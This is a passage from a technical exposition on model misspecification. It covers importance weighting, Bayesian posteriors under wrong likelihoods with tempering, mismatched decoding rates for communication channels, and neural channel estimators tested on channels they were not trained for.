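A family that contains the truth also does worse on new inputs, but only while data are limited. Suppose y has noise of variance v and the designer fits a quadratic to n examples between 0 and 1. Errors in the fitted coefficients add about 3v/n to the mean squared error between 0 and 1, and about 255v/n between 1 and 2. Both go to zero as n grows, but the straight line's error of 1.339 remains.

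### Importance weighting and its cost

Shimodaira's remedy is to weight the loss on each training example by w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of the input's density in use to its density in training. For any loss ℓ(x),

Σ Q(x) w(x) ℓ(x) = Σ P(x) ℓ(x),

so the weighted fit converges to the best member of the family for the environment in use. This only works if the training data cover the inputs met in use. No weights can rescue the line trained between 0 and 1, because it has no examples between 1 and 2.

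Suppose instead that the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 2. Without weights, the fit tends to 2x − 2/3, which has an error of 0.089 between 1 and 2. The correct weights are 2 for inputs above 1 and 0 for inputs below, so the weighted fit tends to the best line for the new inputs, with an error of 0.0056. But weighting discards half the examples. If the outputs have noise of variance 10, the approximate errors in use, excluding the noise, are as follows.

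| Training examples | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 240 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

As a rule of thumb, n weighted examples are worth n/(1 + χ²(P||Q)) unweighted ones, because 1 + χ²(P||Q) is the mean squared weight. Suppose the inputs are distributed like the signal in the Gaussian example, with variance 4 in training and variance 1 in use. The chi-squared divergence is then 0.51, and weighting reduces the effective sample size by about a third. If the variances are swapped, the divergence is infinite, and a few rare examples with enormous weights can dominate the fit.

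The reduction in effective sample size also compounds with the number of inputs. With 20 independent inputs, each going from variance 4 to variance 1, the divisor is 1.51²⁰, or about 3,900, so 10,000 examples give an effective sample of fewer than three. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 reduces the variance, but the fit no longer converges to the best member of the family for the new inputs. If the family contains the truth, the weights are unnecessary given enough data. The weights are density ratios, which also appear in some bounds on error after a shift.

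In practice the weights are usually unknown too. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* proposes estimating the ratio of the two input densities directly. According to the paper, estimating each density separately and then dividing tends to work poorly, because density estimation is itself hard.

### Bayesian inference with a wrong model

A Bayesian fit keeps a whole distribution over θ, the posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. A misspecified likelihood does lasting damage, like the wrong noise model in Gorle and Weissman's channel example. After n observations, the posterior at θ relative to θ* is roughly the ratio of their priors times

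exp{−n[D(P||Q_θ) − D(P||Q_θ*)]}.

The posterior therefore concentrates on the same pseudo-true parameter as maximum likelihood.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reports that Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2012 that, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹/n. Ordinary standard errors use the same covariance, so Bayesian intervals have the same fault. When a Gaussian family is fitted to Laplace data, a 95% interval for the variance contains the true value in only about 78% of large samples.

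A posterior can also become nearly certain without good reason. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and a model that allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally wrong. If both have equal prior probability, the posterior odds in favour of 0.8 after *h* heads and *t* tails are 4^(*h* − *t*). In more than a third of runs of 100 tosses, *h* and *t* differ by at least 10, and the posterior then favours one of the wrong values by at least a million to one.

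### An experiment where the posterior overfits

Grünwald and van Ommen (revised journal version, 2017) use ordinary linear regression in their main experiment. There are 50 possible inputs, and the Bayesian learner averages over models that use the first p of them, for every p from 0 to 50. Every model assumes that the noise has the same variance at all inputs. In the true environment, all the inputs and the output are exactly zero with probability 1/2, independently for each data point. Otherwise, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the output is noise of variance 0.05 plus 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs.

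The family contains the true regression function, which uses four inputs. The best member combines that function with a constant noise variance of 0.025, the average over the two types of point. This member is closest to the truth in relative entropy and has the lowest squared error.

Even so, the posterior favoured models with many more than four inputs. Up to a sample size of about 100, its average squared error was roughly three times that of the best model in the family, and the error it predicted was too low. It eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer with 100 possible inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many inputs it might never recover, though they do not prove this. When they removed the points at zero and gave all outputs noise of variance 0.025, so that the model was correct, standard Bayesian inference did very well with either 50 or 100 inputs.

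A Bayesian prediction can have low log loss but high squared error because it averages many models, and the average need not resemble any of them. All the plausible regression functions pass close to zero when the inputs are zero, but the complex ones disagree elsewhere. The averaged prediction is therefore narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which matches the true noise pattern better than any single model in the family can. This gives it a low log loss, but its regression function is overfitted, so its squared error is high. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayesian inference is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss.

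This is consistent with the concentration theorems, which need stronger conditions than their counterparts for correct models. The 2017 version shows that the standard theorems do not apply to this regression problem.

### Tempering the posterior

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. Ordinary Bayesian inference has η = 1, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. In a large sample with one parameter, the posterior variance becomes 1/(ηnA), so setting η = A/B makes it equal the sandwich variance. For the Laplace data, this η is 0.4.

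Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it predicts every observation from the ones before it, and it picks the η with the smallest total loss. In its main version, the loss is the average log loss of individual models drawn from the posterior, not the log loss of their averaged prediction. An η therefore doesn't score well just because averaging models that disagree gives good predictions.

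In the regression experiment, SafeBayes chose values of η below 1. It needed about twice as many observations as in the experiment with a correct model, which is reasonable because half the points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference. Choosing η by maximising the likelihood of the data failed badly, and so did cross-validation with log loss, but cross-validation with squared error worked.

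It is uncertain how often real data cause this failure. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own data "evilly chosen", and the effect shrank when the easy points were near zero rather than exactly at zero. One prior from the regression literature also worked well until they increased the share of easy points.

Much of the later work that Jewson reviews is about how to choose η. Lyddon and colleagues (2018) calibrate it with a Bayesian form of resampling, and Syring and Martin (2019) adjust it until intervals contain θ* as often as they should. With several parameters, a single η generally cannot reproduce the whole sandwich covariance, because it scales the posterior's width by the same factor in every direction. Giummolè and colleagues (2019) and Frazier and colleagues (2023) instead change the shape of the likelihood so that the posterior covariance matches the sandwich covariance.

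Other researchers replace log loss. The ordinary posterior is the distribution over θ that minimises its average log loss on the data plus its relative entropy to the prior. Bissiri and colleagues (2016) allow any loss in that formula. Log loss has no upper limit, so one outlier can move the fit a long way. A loss that limits this effect gives a more stable fit. The posterior then concentrates on a different member of the family, the one closest to the truth by a different measure. The designer also has to set the scale of the new loss, because doubling the loss leaves that member unchanged but halves the posterior's variance in large samples.

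## Decoding a message with the wrong model of the channel

A decoder uses its model of the channel only to rank the messages that the transmitter might have sent. Many errors in the model don't change this ranking, whereas almost any change in an estimator's model changes its output. A decoder with a badly wrong model can therefore perform as well as one with the correct model, but a slightly different error can make communication impossible.

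### The decoder and its score

Let W be a memoryless channel, which turns an input symbol x into an output symbol y with probability W(y|x), independently in each use. The transmitter and the receiver share a codebook of M codewords, one for each message, and each codeword is n symbols long. The rate is R = (ln M)/n nats per channel use (one bit is 0.693 nats).

The best decoder multiplies the probabilities W(y|x) over the n symbols of each codeword and picks the codeword with the largest product. A mismatched decoder does the same with an estimate V in place of W. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) lists several causes of mismatch. A phone's estimate of a fading channel is never exact, and a chip rounds its arithmetic. An engineer who knows W may choose a simpler V because the correct products take too long to compute.

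Let p(x) be the proportion of symbol x in the codebook, and let I(W) be the mutual information between input and output when the inputs follow p. With the best decoder, random codebooks can reach any rate below I(W) with a probability of error that goes to zero as the codewords get longer. For a given p, I(W) is therefore the matched optimum and I(V) is the promised performance. The largest I(W) over all p is the capacity of the channel.

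Some decoders reach the capacity of any memoryless channel with finitely many symbols without an estimate of W, so ignorance of W does not by itself force a loss. One of them picks the codeword with the highest empirical mutual information with the received sequence. But according to Scarlett and colleagues, nobody has found an efficient way to compute or approximate these decoders. The mismatch penalty comes from using a decoder simple enough to build, which multiplies one score per symbol.

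### GMI, LM rate and mismatch capacity

The mismatch capacity is the highest rate at which the probability of error can go to zero when the decoder uses the model V, the true channel is W, and the designer may choose any codebook. No computable general formula for it is known, so researchers use lower bounds from random codebooks, chiefly the generalized mutual information (GMI) and the LM rate.

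For the GMI, the designer draws every symbol of every codeword independently from p. The argument has three steps.

1. Raising all scores to a power s > 0 leaves their order unchanged. By Markov's inequality, the probability that one wrong codeword scores at least as high as the sent one is at most the expected value of its score to the power s, divided by the sent codeword's score to the power s.
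2. Both scores are products over n symbols, so this bound equals exp(−n × the average of i(x, y)) over the n symbols, where i(x, y) = ln[V(y|x)^s / Σ p(x′)V(y|x′)^s].
3. There are about exp(nR) wrong codewords. The probability that any of them wins is at most exp(nR) times the bound in step 2, which goes to zero if R is below the expected value of i(x, y) in the true channel.

The best s gives the highest rate:

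GMI = max over s ≥ 0 of Σ p(x)W(y|x) ln[V(y|x)^s / Σ p(x′)V(y|x′)^s].

For the LM rate, the designer draws codewords at random from those that contain each symbol in exactly the proportion p(x). If the decoder multiplied its score by a factor e^a(x) for each symbol x, every codeword would gain the same total factor and the ranking would not change. The formula can therefore include any such function a:

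LM rate = max over s ≥ 0 and a of Σ p(x)W(y|x) ln[V(y|x)^s e^a(x) / Σ p(x′)V(y|x′)^s e^a(x′)].

Setting a to zero gives the GMI, so the LM rate is never lower than the GMI. The two kinds of codebook reach the same rate with a matched decoder, but may not with a mismatched one. Suppose a channel flips every bit with probability 0.1, but the receiver's model V has 0s flipping with probability 0.1 and 1s with probability 0.5. Decoding with V favors wrong codewords that have unusually many 1s. If 0s and 1s are equally likely, the GMI is about 0.46 bits. If every codeword has the same number of 1s, the bias affects them all equally, and the rate is 0.531 bits, the channel's capacity.

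The LM rate also equals the smallest mutual information I(U) over all test channels U that give the same output distribution as W and have an average log-score under V at least as high as that of W. An error occurs when the received sequence looks as if one of these channels had produced it from a wrong codeword. For one random codeword, the probability of this is about exp(−nI(U)), so the test channel with the smallest I(U) limits the rate.

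*On Information Rates for Mismatched Decoders* (Merhav, Kaplan and colleagues, 1994) proved that the LM rate is exact for random codebooks. Under a mild condition, their average probability of error goes to one at any higher rate. Codes with more structure may still achieve higher rates.

Mismatch capacity is defined using the best codebook, which may depend on W, but a designer with a wrong model does not know W. Ganti, Lapidoth and Telatar (2000), in *Mismatched Decoding Revisited*, therefore suggest that the rate of a typical random codebook can be a better guide for engineers who did not foresee the mismatch. Mahmood, Viswanathan and Du (2026), in *Lossy Joint Source-Channel Coding over Unknown Channels*, study a design whose input distribution and decoder both come from an assumed channel. Their decoder has a free parameter corresponding to s, and with the best setting its rate is again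 the GMI.

### A guarantee in relative entropy

Any choice of s gives a rate that the decoder can reach, so one can set s = 1 and skip the maximisation. Write W(y) = Σ p(x)W(y|x) and V(y) = Σ p(x)V(y|x) for the output distributions of the true and the assumed channel. The rate at s = 1 is

Σ p(x)W(y|x) ln[V(y|x)/V(y)].

The matched optimum I(W) is the same sum with W inside the logarithm. The difference between the two is

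Σ p(x)W(y|x) ln[W(y|x)/V(y|x)] − Σ W(y) ln[W(y)/V(y)].

The first sum is the relative entropy between the channels averaged over inputs, written D(W||V) here. The second is the relative entropy between the output distributions, which is never negative. Hence

GMI ≥ I(W) − D(W||V),

and the mismatch penalty is at most D(W||V).

Unlike under log loss, the relative entropy here is only an upper bound on the loss, because the decoder uses V only to rank possible messages. Scarlett and colleagues show that the exact loss for the LM rate is the smallest value of D(W||V′) among all channels V′ that are equivalent to V in the rate formula. These channels differ from V only by a power s, a factor for each input and a factor for each output.

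The guarantee fails if V assigns zero probability to an output that W can produce, because D(W||V) is then infinite. The decoder may fail too, because a long message will almost certainly produce at least one such output, which gives the transmitted codeword a score of zero.

### The binary symmetric channel

A binary symmetric channel flips each bit with the same probability ε, its error rate. The capacity is 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). Suppose the receiver assumes an error rate of 0.05, but the true rate is 0.10.

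| Figure | Bits per channel use |
|---|---|
| Promised performance | 0.714 |
| Matched optimum | 0.531 |
| Actual performance | 0.531 |
| Guarantee from D(W\|\|V) | 0.501 |

The shortfall is 0.183 bits and the mismatch penalty is zero. A codeword of length n that differs from the received sequence in d places scores δ^d (1 − δ)^(n − d), where δ is the assumed error rate. For every δ between 0 and ½, the score falls as d rises, so the decoder picks the codeword with the fewest differences whether or not δ is correct. In the GMI formula, the best s is 0.75, which turns the assumed odds of 19 to 1 into the true odds of 9 to 1.

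The guaranteed rate can be far below the rate the decoder achieves. With an assumed error rate of 0.001, the guarantee is 0.002 bits, and with a smaller but nonzero error rate it is negative, although the decoder still reaches 0.531 bits. If the assumed error rate is exactly zero, however, a single flipped bit eliminates the sent codeword, and the achievable rate is zero.

The rate is also zero if δ is ½ or more. At ½ every codeword has the same score, and above ½ the decoder picks the codeword that differs most from the received sequence. Changing the estimate from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore reduces the rate from the matched capacity to zero, although the two estimates are very close by all four distances defined earlier. Scarlett and colleagues describe the same behaviour for every channel with two inputs and two outputs, where the LM rate is either the matched capacity or zero.

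A wrong estimate can still harm the system when the penalty is zero, because the transmitter has to fix the rate before it sends anything. If it relies on the estimated capacity of 0.714 bits and sends at 0.7, a random code will fail almost every time, by the result of Merhav and colleagues. If the receiver instead assumes 0.10 when the truth is 0.05, a code designed for 0.531 bits works well, but the transmitter gives up 0.183 bits that the channel could have carried.

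A wrong model matters even less for erasure channels, which deliver each symbol either intact or marked as missing. Mahmood and colleagues show that a design based on any erasure probability strictly between 0 and 1 reaches the capacity of the true erasure channel. A missing symbol changes the score of every codeword by the same factor, so the assumed probability doesn't affect their ranking.

### Why the worst-case loss is a square root

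Patel, Molina and Guillén i Fàbregas (2025), in *Achievable Rates and Error Exponents for a Class of Mismatched Compound Channels*, ask what rate a receiver can reliably achieve when its channel estimate V is only known to be close to the true channel W. They consider every W with D(V||W) ≤ r, where r is small, and look for the one with the lowest achievable rate. This relative entropy has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the guarantee. When V and W are close, the two relative entropies agree to leading order, because both are about half the chi-squared divergence.

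Their theorem covers the GMI and the LM rate. To leading order, the worst-case rate is

I(V) − √(2rv),

where v is a variance of the information density, i(x, y) = ln[V(y|x)/V(y)]. To compute v, take the variance of i over the outputs that V gives for each input, and average over the inputs.

The square root comes from a short calculation. With s = 1, the rate is the expected value of i(x, y) in the true channel, so it changes in proportion to the difference W − V. Let m(x) be the mean of i(x, y) over the outputs for input x. The probabilities in each channel sum to one, so subtracting m(x) does not affect the change in the rate:

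Σ p(x)[W(y|x) − V(y|x)][i(x, y) − m(x)].

For small r, the condition D(V||W) ≤ r means that Σ p(x)[W(y|x) − V(y|x)]²/V(y|x) is at most about 2r. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the change to at most √(2rv). The channel that attains this limit moves probability from outputs that identify the input well to outputs that identify it badly.

The worst-case loss grows with the square root of r, which has an infinite slope at zero, so the loss rises fastest when r is near zero. If r grows by a factor of 100, from 0.0001 to 0.01, the worst-case loss grows only by a factor of 10. Patel and colleagues conclude that even a small mismatch causes a severe penalty. This seems to contradict the guarantee that the loss is at most D(W||V), a bound proportional to r, not its square root.

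The two results measure different losses. The guarantee bounds the mismatch penalty, I(W) minus the actual rate. The theorem gives the worst-case shortfall, I(V) minus the actual rate, which also includes I(V) − I(W), the difference in mutual information between the assumed channel and a possibly noisier true one. This difference accounts for the √r growth. In a numerical example with three inputs and three outputs, Patel and colleagues found that the mismatched decoder's worst-case rate was very close to the mutual information of the worst channel, so a decoder that knew the true channel would have done hardly any better.

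The binary symmetric channel shows the same division. The assumed error rate is 0.05 in every row below, and each row's true channel is the worst one at that row's distance from the estimate.

| True error rate | Shortfall (bits) | √(2rv) (bits) | Upper bound on the penalty, D(W\|\|V) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.051 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.000015 |
| 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.0014 |
| 0.10 | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.030 |

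The actual penalty is zero in all three rows. In the last row, r is large enough that the terms neglected in the theorem matter, so the formula slightly underestimates the shortfall.

Suppose a receiver estimates an error rate near 0.05 from m known pilot bits. The relative entropy between the estimated and true channels is then about 1/(2m) nats on average. With 1,000 pilot bits this is 0.0005 nats, at which the shortfall can be about 0.03 bits but the penalty is at most 0.0007 bits. More pilot bits would therefore do little for the decoder and would mainly help the transmitter choose a safe rate.

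### Nearest-neighbour decoding

Many receivers assume that the channel adds Gaussian noise to the signal. The most likely codeword is then the one at the smallest distance from the received sequence, measured by the sum of squared differences. Real noise is often not Gaussian. Lapidoth showed in 1996 that with a random Gaussian codebook of power P, and any additive noise of power N, this nearest-neighbour decoder can still reach

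½ ln(1 + P/N),

which is the capacity for Gaussian noise of the same power.

The formula for the GMI shows why. If V is Gaussian, ln V(y|x) depends on x and y only through (y − x)², and for a Gaussian codebook the logarithm of the denominator depends only on y². The expected value in the true channel therefore depends on the noise only through the averages of these squares, N and P + N, so any two kinds of noise with the same power give the same rate.

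If the designer has the right noise power, the decoder achieves the predicted rate, but the gap between that rate and capacity, the mismatch penalty, can still be unlimited. Suppose the noise is always either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and P = 4. The nearest-neighbour decoder with a Gaussian codebook gets the predicted 1.16 bits per channel use. A designer who knew the noise distribution could send numbers between −0.9 and 0.9. The received value would be positive exactly when the noise was +1, so the receiver could subtract the noise and recover the number. Since a real number can encode any number of bits, the capacity is infinite.

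To mark this distinction, Mahmood and colleagues call a design robust if it keeps its promised rate in every environment in a class, and universal if it does as well in each environment as a code made for it. Lapidoth's result is only about robustness.

A constant offset in the noise also lowers the rate, because the decoder treats it as noise power. If the noise in the example had variance 1 and mean 1, its power would be 2 and the rate would fall from 1.16 to 0.79 bits. Scarlett and colleagues avoid this loss with a codebook in which the symbols of every codeword have nearly the same sum. The offset then changes all the distances by nearly the same amount, and the rate returns to 1.16 bits. The factor e^a(x) in the LM rate uses the same idea.

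Knowing that the noise is additive also reduces the worst-case loss. Patel and colleagues compare the worst-case rates with and without this knowledge for a receiver that assumes Gaussian noise. If signal and noise have equal power, the rate under the assumed model is 0.5 bits. For r = 0.01, the leading term of the loss is 0.07 bits if the true channel must add noise that is independent of the signal, and 0.12 bits if it may be any channel within that distance.

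### A disputed theorem about two inputs

Engineers can compute the GMI and the LM rate for a given p with standard software, but the mismatch capacity is much harder to compute. Csiszár and Narayan showed that a general formula for it would also solve Shannon's old problem of finding the zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which a noisy channel makes no errors. The connection comes from using a noiseless channel with a decoder that gives an input symbol x a score of 1 if the noisy channel could confuse x with the received symbol, and 0 otherwise. If ties count as errors, this decoder succeeds only with codebooks that are free of errors on the noisy channel.

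Hui, one of the researchers who first derived the LM rate, conjectured that it equals the mismatch capacity. By 1994, several researchers had shown that this is not true of all channels, but it still seemed to hold for channels with two input symbols. Balakirsky published a proof of that case in 1995, and Ganti and colleagues still cited the result as correct in 2000.

In 2015, Scarlett, Somekh-Baruch, Martinez and Guillén i Fàbregas found a counter-example numerically. Its channel has inputs 0 and 1 and outputs 0, 1 and 2. The decoder uses a table of scores, which need not be probabilities.

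| | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel, input 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Channel, input 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Score, input 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score, input 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.36 |

The scores fit the channel poorly. An output of 2 proves that the input was 1, but the decoder only multiplies the score by 1.36. An output of 1 is evidence for input 1, but the decoder counts it as evidence for input 0.

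With the best input distribution, the LM rate of this pair is between 0.136874 and 0.136900 nats. The counter-example reaches at least 0.137998 nats, about 0.8% more. This difference is enough to refute the theorem, but it is small compared with the loss from the bad scores, since a matched decoder could reach at least 0.42 nats.

A code can beat the LM rate only if its codewords are not independent. The 2015 construction treats two successive uses of the channel as one and arranges the codewords in clusters. The centre of a cluster determines which pairs of symbols are 11, and the codewords in the cluster differ only in how they fill the other pairs with 00, 01 and 10. The choice of centre carries 0.0356 nats per pair and the choice within the cluster carries 0.2404, for a total of 0.276 nats per pair, or 0.138 nats per use of the channel.

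The 2015 paper did not identify the error in Balakirsky's proof, "despite considerable effort". *Diagnosing the Refuted Mismatched Decoding Converse for Binary-Input Channels* (Scarlett, 2026) located it, with what the paper declares was significant AI assistance. Balakirsky starts from the test channels in the second form of the LM rate. No code with a rate above I(U) can work on the test channel U. Balakirsky then uses a "permutation lemma" to claim that a code which fails on U must also fail on W, because W has the same output distribution and no better an average score. If this were true, no code could beat the smallest I(U), which is the LM rate.

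Scarlett checked the lemma using a test channel U with I(U) = 0.13689 nats and clustered codes with a slightly higher rate, 0.1375. The lemma applies to idealised versions of the channels W and U, in which every output sequence has exactly the expected proportions of symbols. As the codewords get longer, the probability of error goes to zero on the idealised W but not on the idealised U, so the lemma is false. Scarlett traces the fault to two steps in the proof and shows that the proposition containing them is also false in general, so a small change is unlikely to fix the proof.

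### What remains open

Csiszár and Narayan proposed a weaker conjecture. If one treats blocks of k symbols as single symbols and computes the LM rate for the blocks, the rate per original symbol may rise, and the conjecture is that it approaches the mismatch capacity as k grows. Nobody has refuted this or proved it beyond special cases, such as channels and scores with two inputs and two outputs. Even a full proof would give the capacity only as a limit over ever longer blocks, which is hard to compute.

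Molina and Guillén i Fàbregas (2026), in *Mismatch Capacity under Stochastic Decoding*, proved the corresponding statement for a stochastic decoder, which picks a codeword at random with probabilities proportional to the scores, instead of always picking the one with the highest score. This decoder has the same capacity as the usual one when the model is correct, but when the model is wrong, its capacity depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

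Molina and Guillén i Fàbregas give the exact penalty for the binary symmetric channel. If the assumed error rate δ is between the true rate and ½, the penalty equals D(W||V), the upper bound in the guarantee. When the true error rate is 0.10, assuming 0.25 reduces the achievable rate from 0.531 to 0.426 bits, and assuming 0.40 reduces it to 0.20 bits. Assuming 0.05 does not reduce it. A receiver that overestimates the noise spreads its choice over too many wrong codewords. If it underestimates the noise but δ is above zero, it concentrates on the best candidates and does no worse than the usual decoder.

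Engineers who need a quantity to optimise usually use the generalised mutual information (GMI). *Vectorized Generalized Nearest Neighbor Decoding for In-block Memory Channel* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to design a nearest-neighbour decoder for channels whose symbols share a disturbance, such as an unknown phase. The decoder first transforms the received block and rescales the codewords, and the paper derives the best choice of both by maximising the GMI. The decoder can achieve the resulting rate, but nobody knows how far that rate is below the mismatch capacity. Calculating the GMI also requires an explicit score for every codeword and the true distribution of the channel, and the true distribution is usually unknown when a trained neural receiver is used in a new environment.

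## Neural receivers on channels they were not trained for

A neural receiver's model of the channel is implicit in its training data, which usually come from a simulator. Researchers therefore measure the effect of a wrong model by experiment, and their results seem to conflict. Some receivers lose almost nothing on a new channel, while others stop working.

### What a neural receiver does

A radio channel changes the strength and phase of every symbol sent through it. A conventional receiver first estimates this change from pilots, which are known symbols included in the transmission, and then uses the estimate to recover the data. A neural channel estimator replaces the first step, while a neural receiver replaces both steps and computes the bits from the received pilots and data.

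*Power of Deep Learning for Channel Estimation and Signal Detection in OFDM* (Ye, Li and Juang, 2017) describes an early neural receiver for orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G use to spread data over many narrow frequency bands called subcarriers. The system has 64 subcarriers. Each network receives one block of pilots and one block of data as 256 real numbers and outputs 16 of the transmitted bits. Eight networks recover the whole data block.

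The training data come from a simulator, which draws random bits and a random channel and computes the signal that would arrive. The network learns to recover the bits from that signal. With a pilot on every subcarrier, it did about as well as a conventional receiver that knew the channel's covariance. With only eight pilots, the conventional receiver's error rate stopped falling once the SNR passed 10 dB (signal power ten times noise power). The network's error rate kept falling, and Ye and colleagues attribute this to its having learned the characteristics of the simulated channels.

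### A function made of straight pieces

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for MIMO Channel Estimation*, explain why such networks succeed and one way they fail. They study a base station with d antennas that receives one pilot through a random channel and estimates the channel at each antenna. Their network consists of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as this pattern stays the same, each layer, and therefore the whole network, is a linear operation plus a constant. The network thus divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear formula in each.

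If channel and noise are Gaussian, the best estimator is linear, and a small network can represent it exactly. For one antenna, two units are enough, because

cx = max(0, cx) − max(0, −cx).

For d antennas, 2d units are enough. If the receiver's hardware distorts the signal, the best estimator is nonlinear. Hu and colleagues show that a large enough network with about log₂(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, can approximate it to any accuracy. They also argue that the fitted network's error approaches that of the best network of its size as the training data grow. This assumes that the weights stay bounded and training finds the weights with the lowest training error, which ordinary training methods do not guarantee.

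The simulations agree with this analysis when the training data match the channel. With 20,000 training examples and a linear channel, the network's error was almost the same as the optimal linear estimator's. With a saturating amplifier, the network's error was close to the true optimum and well below the best linear estimator's at high SNR.

The failure comes from regions with no training examples, where the training error doesn't directly constrain the network's formula. The trained network is a fixed function whose pieces share weights, and neighbouring pieces must meet at their common edge, so Hu and colleagues go too far in calling its output in these regions random. But nothing in the training makes the output there right, and the error can grow with distance from the data.

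### Comparison with the linear estimator

For a classical linear estimator with a wrong covariance, the penalty has an exact formula. Suppose the channel at one antenna has variance σ², the noise has variance ν, and the designer assumes a channel variance of s. The designer's multiplier is then s/(s + ν) and the best one is σ²/(σ² + ν). As in the Gaussian example, the penalty is their squared difference times the variance of the observation, σ² + ν:

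ν²(s − σ²)² / [(s + ν)²(σ² + ν)].

With σ² = 4, s = 1 and ν = 1, this gives 0.45, as before. If the antennas have independent channels of equal variance but the designer assumes some other covariance matrix, rotating the coordinates makes the assumed matrix diagonal, and the total penalty is the sum of this expression over its d diagonal entries.

Hu and colleagues mistakenly print this sum with an extra factor of d in every term. For example, with four antennas and σ² = ν = 1, the estimator returns the raw observation in the limit of infinite assumed variance, and its total error is 4. The matched optimum is 2, so the penalty is 2, but the printed formula gives 8, which is more than the whole error. Later in the same paper, the corresponding formula for a network trained on too wide a range of channels does not have the extra factor. The mistake does not affect their mismatch experiments,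 which use one antenna.

In those experiments the true channel variance is 1, and the assumed variance is 2 or 0.2. The formula gives the following mean squared errors for the linear estimator.

| SNR | Matched optimum | Assumed variance 2 | Assumed variance 0.2 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.722 | 1.000 |
| 10 dB | 0.0909 | 0.0930 | 0.156 | 0.100 |
| 25 dB | 0.00315 | 0.00315 | 0.00331 | 0.00316 |

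When Hu and colleagues trained the network on channels of variance 2, its error matched that of the linear estimator that assumed the same wrong variance. When they trained it on channels of variance 0.2, the two errors were still close at 0 dB, but the network's was far higher at 25 dB because, unlike the linear estimator's, it did not keep falling as the SNR rose.

Regions with no training inputs can account for this. If the network is trained and tested at the same SNR, noise at 0 dB spreads out the training inputs, so only about 0.2% of the inputs in use lie beyond the most extreme of 20,000 training inputs. At 25 dB, about 7% do. The estimates also need to be more accurate at 25 dB. If they were off by 0.3 on that 7% of inputs, this would add 0.006 to an error that would otherwise be 0.0033.

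The network trained on variance 0.2 therefore pays for inputs outside its training range on top of the linear estimator's penalty.

### Three kinds of test

3GPP, the mobile network standards body, distinguishes three generalization cases in TR 38.843, its technical report on machine learning for 5G. In case 1, a model is trained and tested on the same scenario. In case 2, it is trained on one scenario and tested on a different one. In case 3, it is trained on a mixture of scenarios and tested on one of them.

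Case 2 alone measures only the shortfall. Estimating the mismatch penalty requires a second model trained on B. Case 3 matters in practice because a phone moves between scenarios, and using one model for all of them avoids having to detect each change and switch models.

### Small changes and small losses

Ye and colleagues tested their receiver on channels it was not trained for by changing the longest echo delay and the number of paths in the simulator. The bit error rate (the share of bits received incorrectly) did not rise significantly. The test was mild because it varied only two parameters of one simulator, and the network received pilots from the new channel, so it could measure much of what had changed. The test also had no second receiver trained on the new values for comparison.

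Chen, Karanov and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Deep Learning-aided Symbol Detectors to Varying Conditions*, tested more kinds of error. In their channel, each received sample mixes the current symbol with echoes of the previous three. The strengths of these four contributions, called taps, are 1, e^(−γ), e^(−2γ) and e^(−3γ), so a larger γ means weaker echoes. The conventional detector, the BCJR algorithm, uses the taps and the whole received sequence to calculate the probability of each symbol. BCJRNet replaces the part of the calculation that depends on the taps with a small neural network trained on 10,000 known symbols.

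Errors of up to 45% in γ hardly affected either detector. The strongest tap does not depend on γ, and the echoes still fade in roughly the right way.

Both detectors lost much more when they assumed too few echoes, especially if the echoes were strong. A detector that assumes no echoes treats them as noise, which affects 36% of the received signal power at γ = 0.5 and less than 2% at γ = 2. A designer who wants a simpler receiver can therefore ignore weak echoes with little loss in performance.

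When the individual taps had random errors, the neural detector did much better than the conventional one. The symbols are +1 or −1, so a Gaussian error in a tap adds the same amount of Gaussian noise whichever symbol was sent. If the errors are independent from symbol to symbol, the network trains on data with the right averages but too much noise, and it learns the averages. The conventional detector uses the wrong tap values as if they were correct.

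This also helps explain a result that surprised Chen and colleagues. When the taps varied and the tap estimates were noisy, the conventional detector sometimes improved if it assumed too few echoes. At γ = 2 the weakest tap is 0.0025, while the typical error in its estimate was 0.22, so ignoring the tap was better than using the estimate.

### A failure that retraining does not repair

Chen and colleagues also trained the network on constant taps and tested it on taps that varied rapidly. It did badly, but its error rate was the same when they trained it on the rapidly varying taps as well. Training on the wrong channel therefore explains little or none of the poor performance, at least for a network of this design, although they describe it as a failure to generalize. By the argument above, the variation acts mainly as noise. At γ = 1 and the largest variation tested, it more than doubles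 the noise relative to the signal.

In another experiment, retraining made the result worse. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Two-Stage Generative Diffusion Framework for Channel Estimation and Port Selection*, study an antenna that can switch between 625 closely spaced positions. A generative network learns what channels across the whole surface typically look like. The estimator combines this with noisy measurements at 121 positions to estimate the channel at the rest. They trained the network on 40,000 simulated indoor channels without a line of sight, where the signal arrives only by reflection and scattering, and then tested the estimator on channels with a line of sight, where one direct path dominates.

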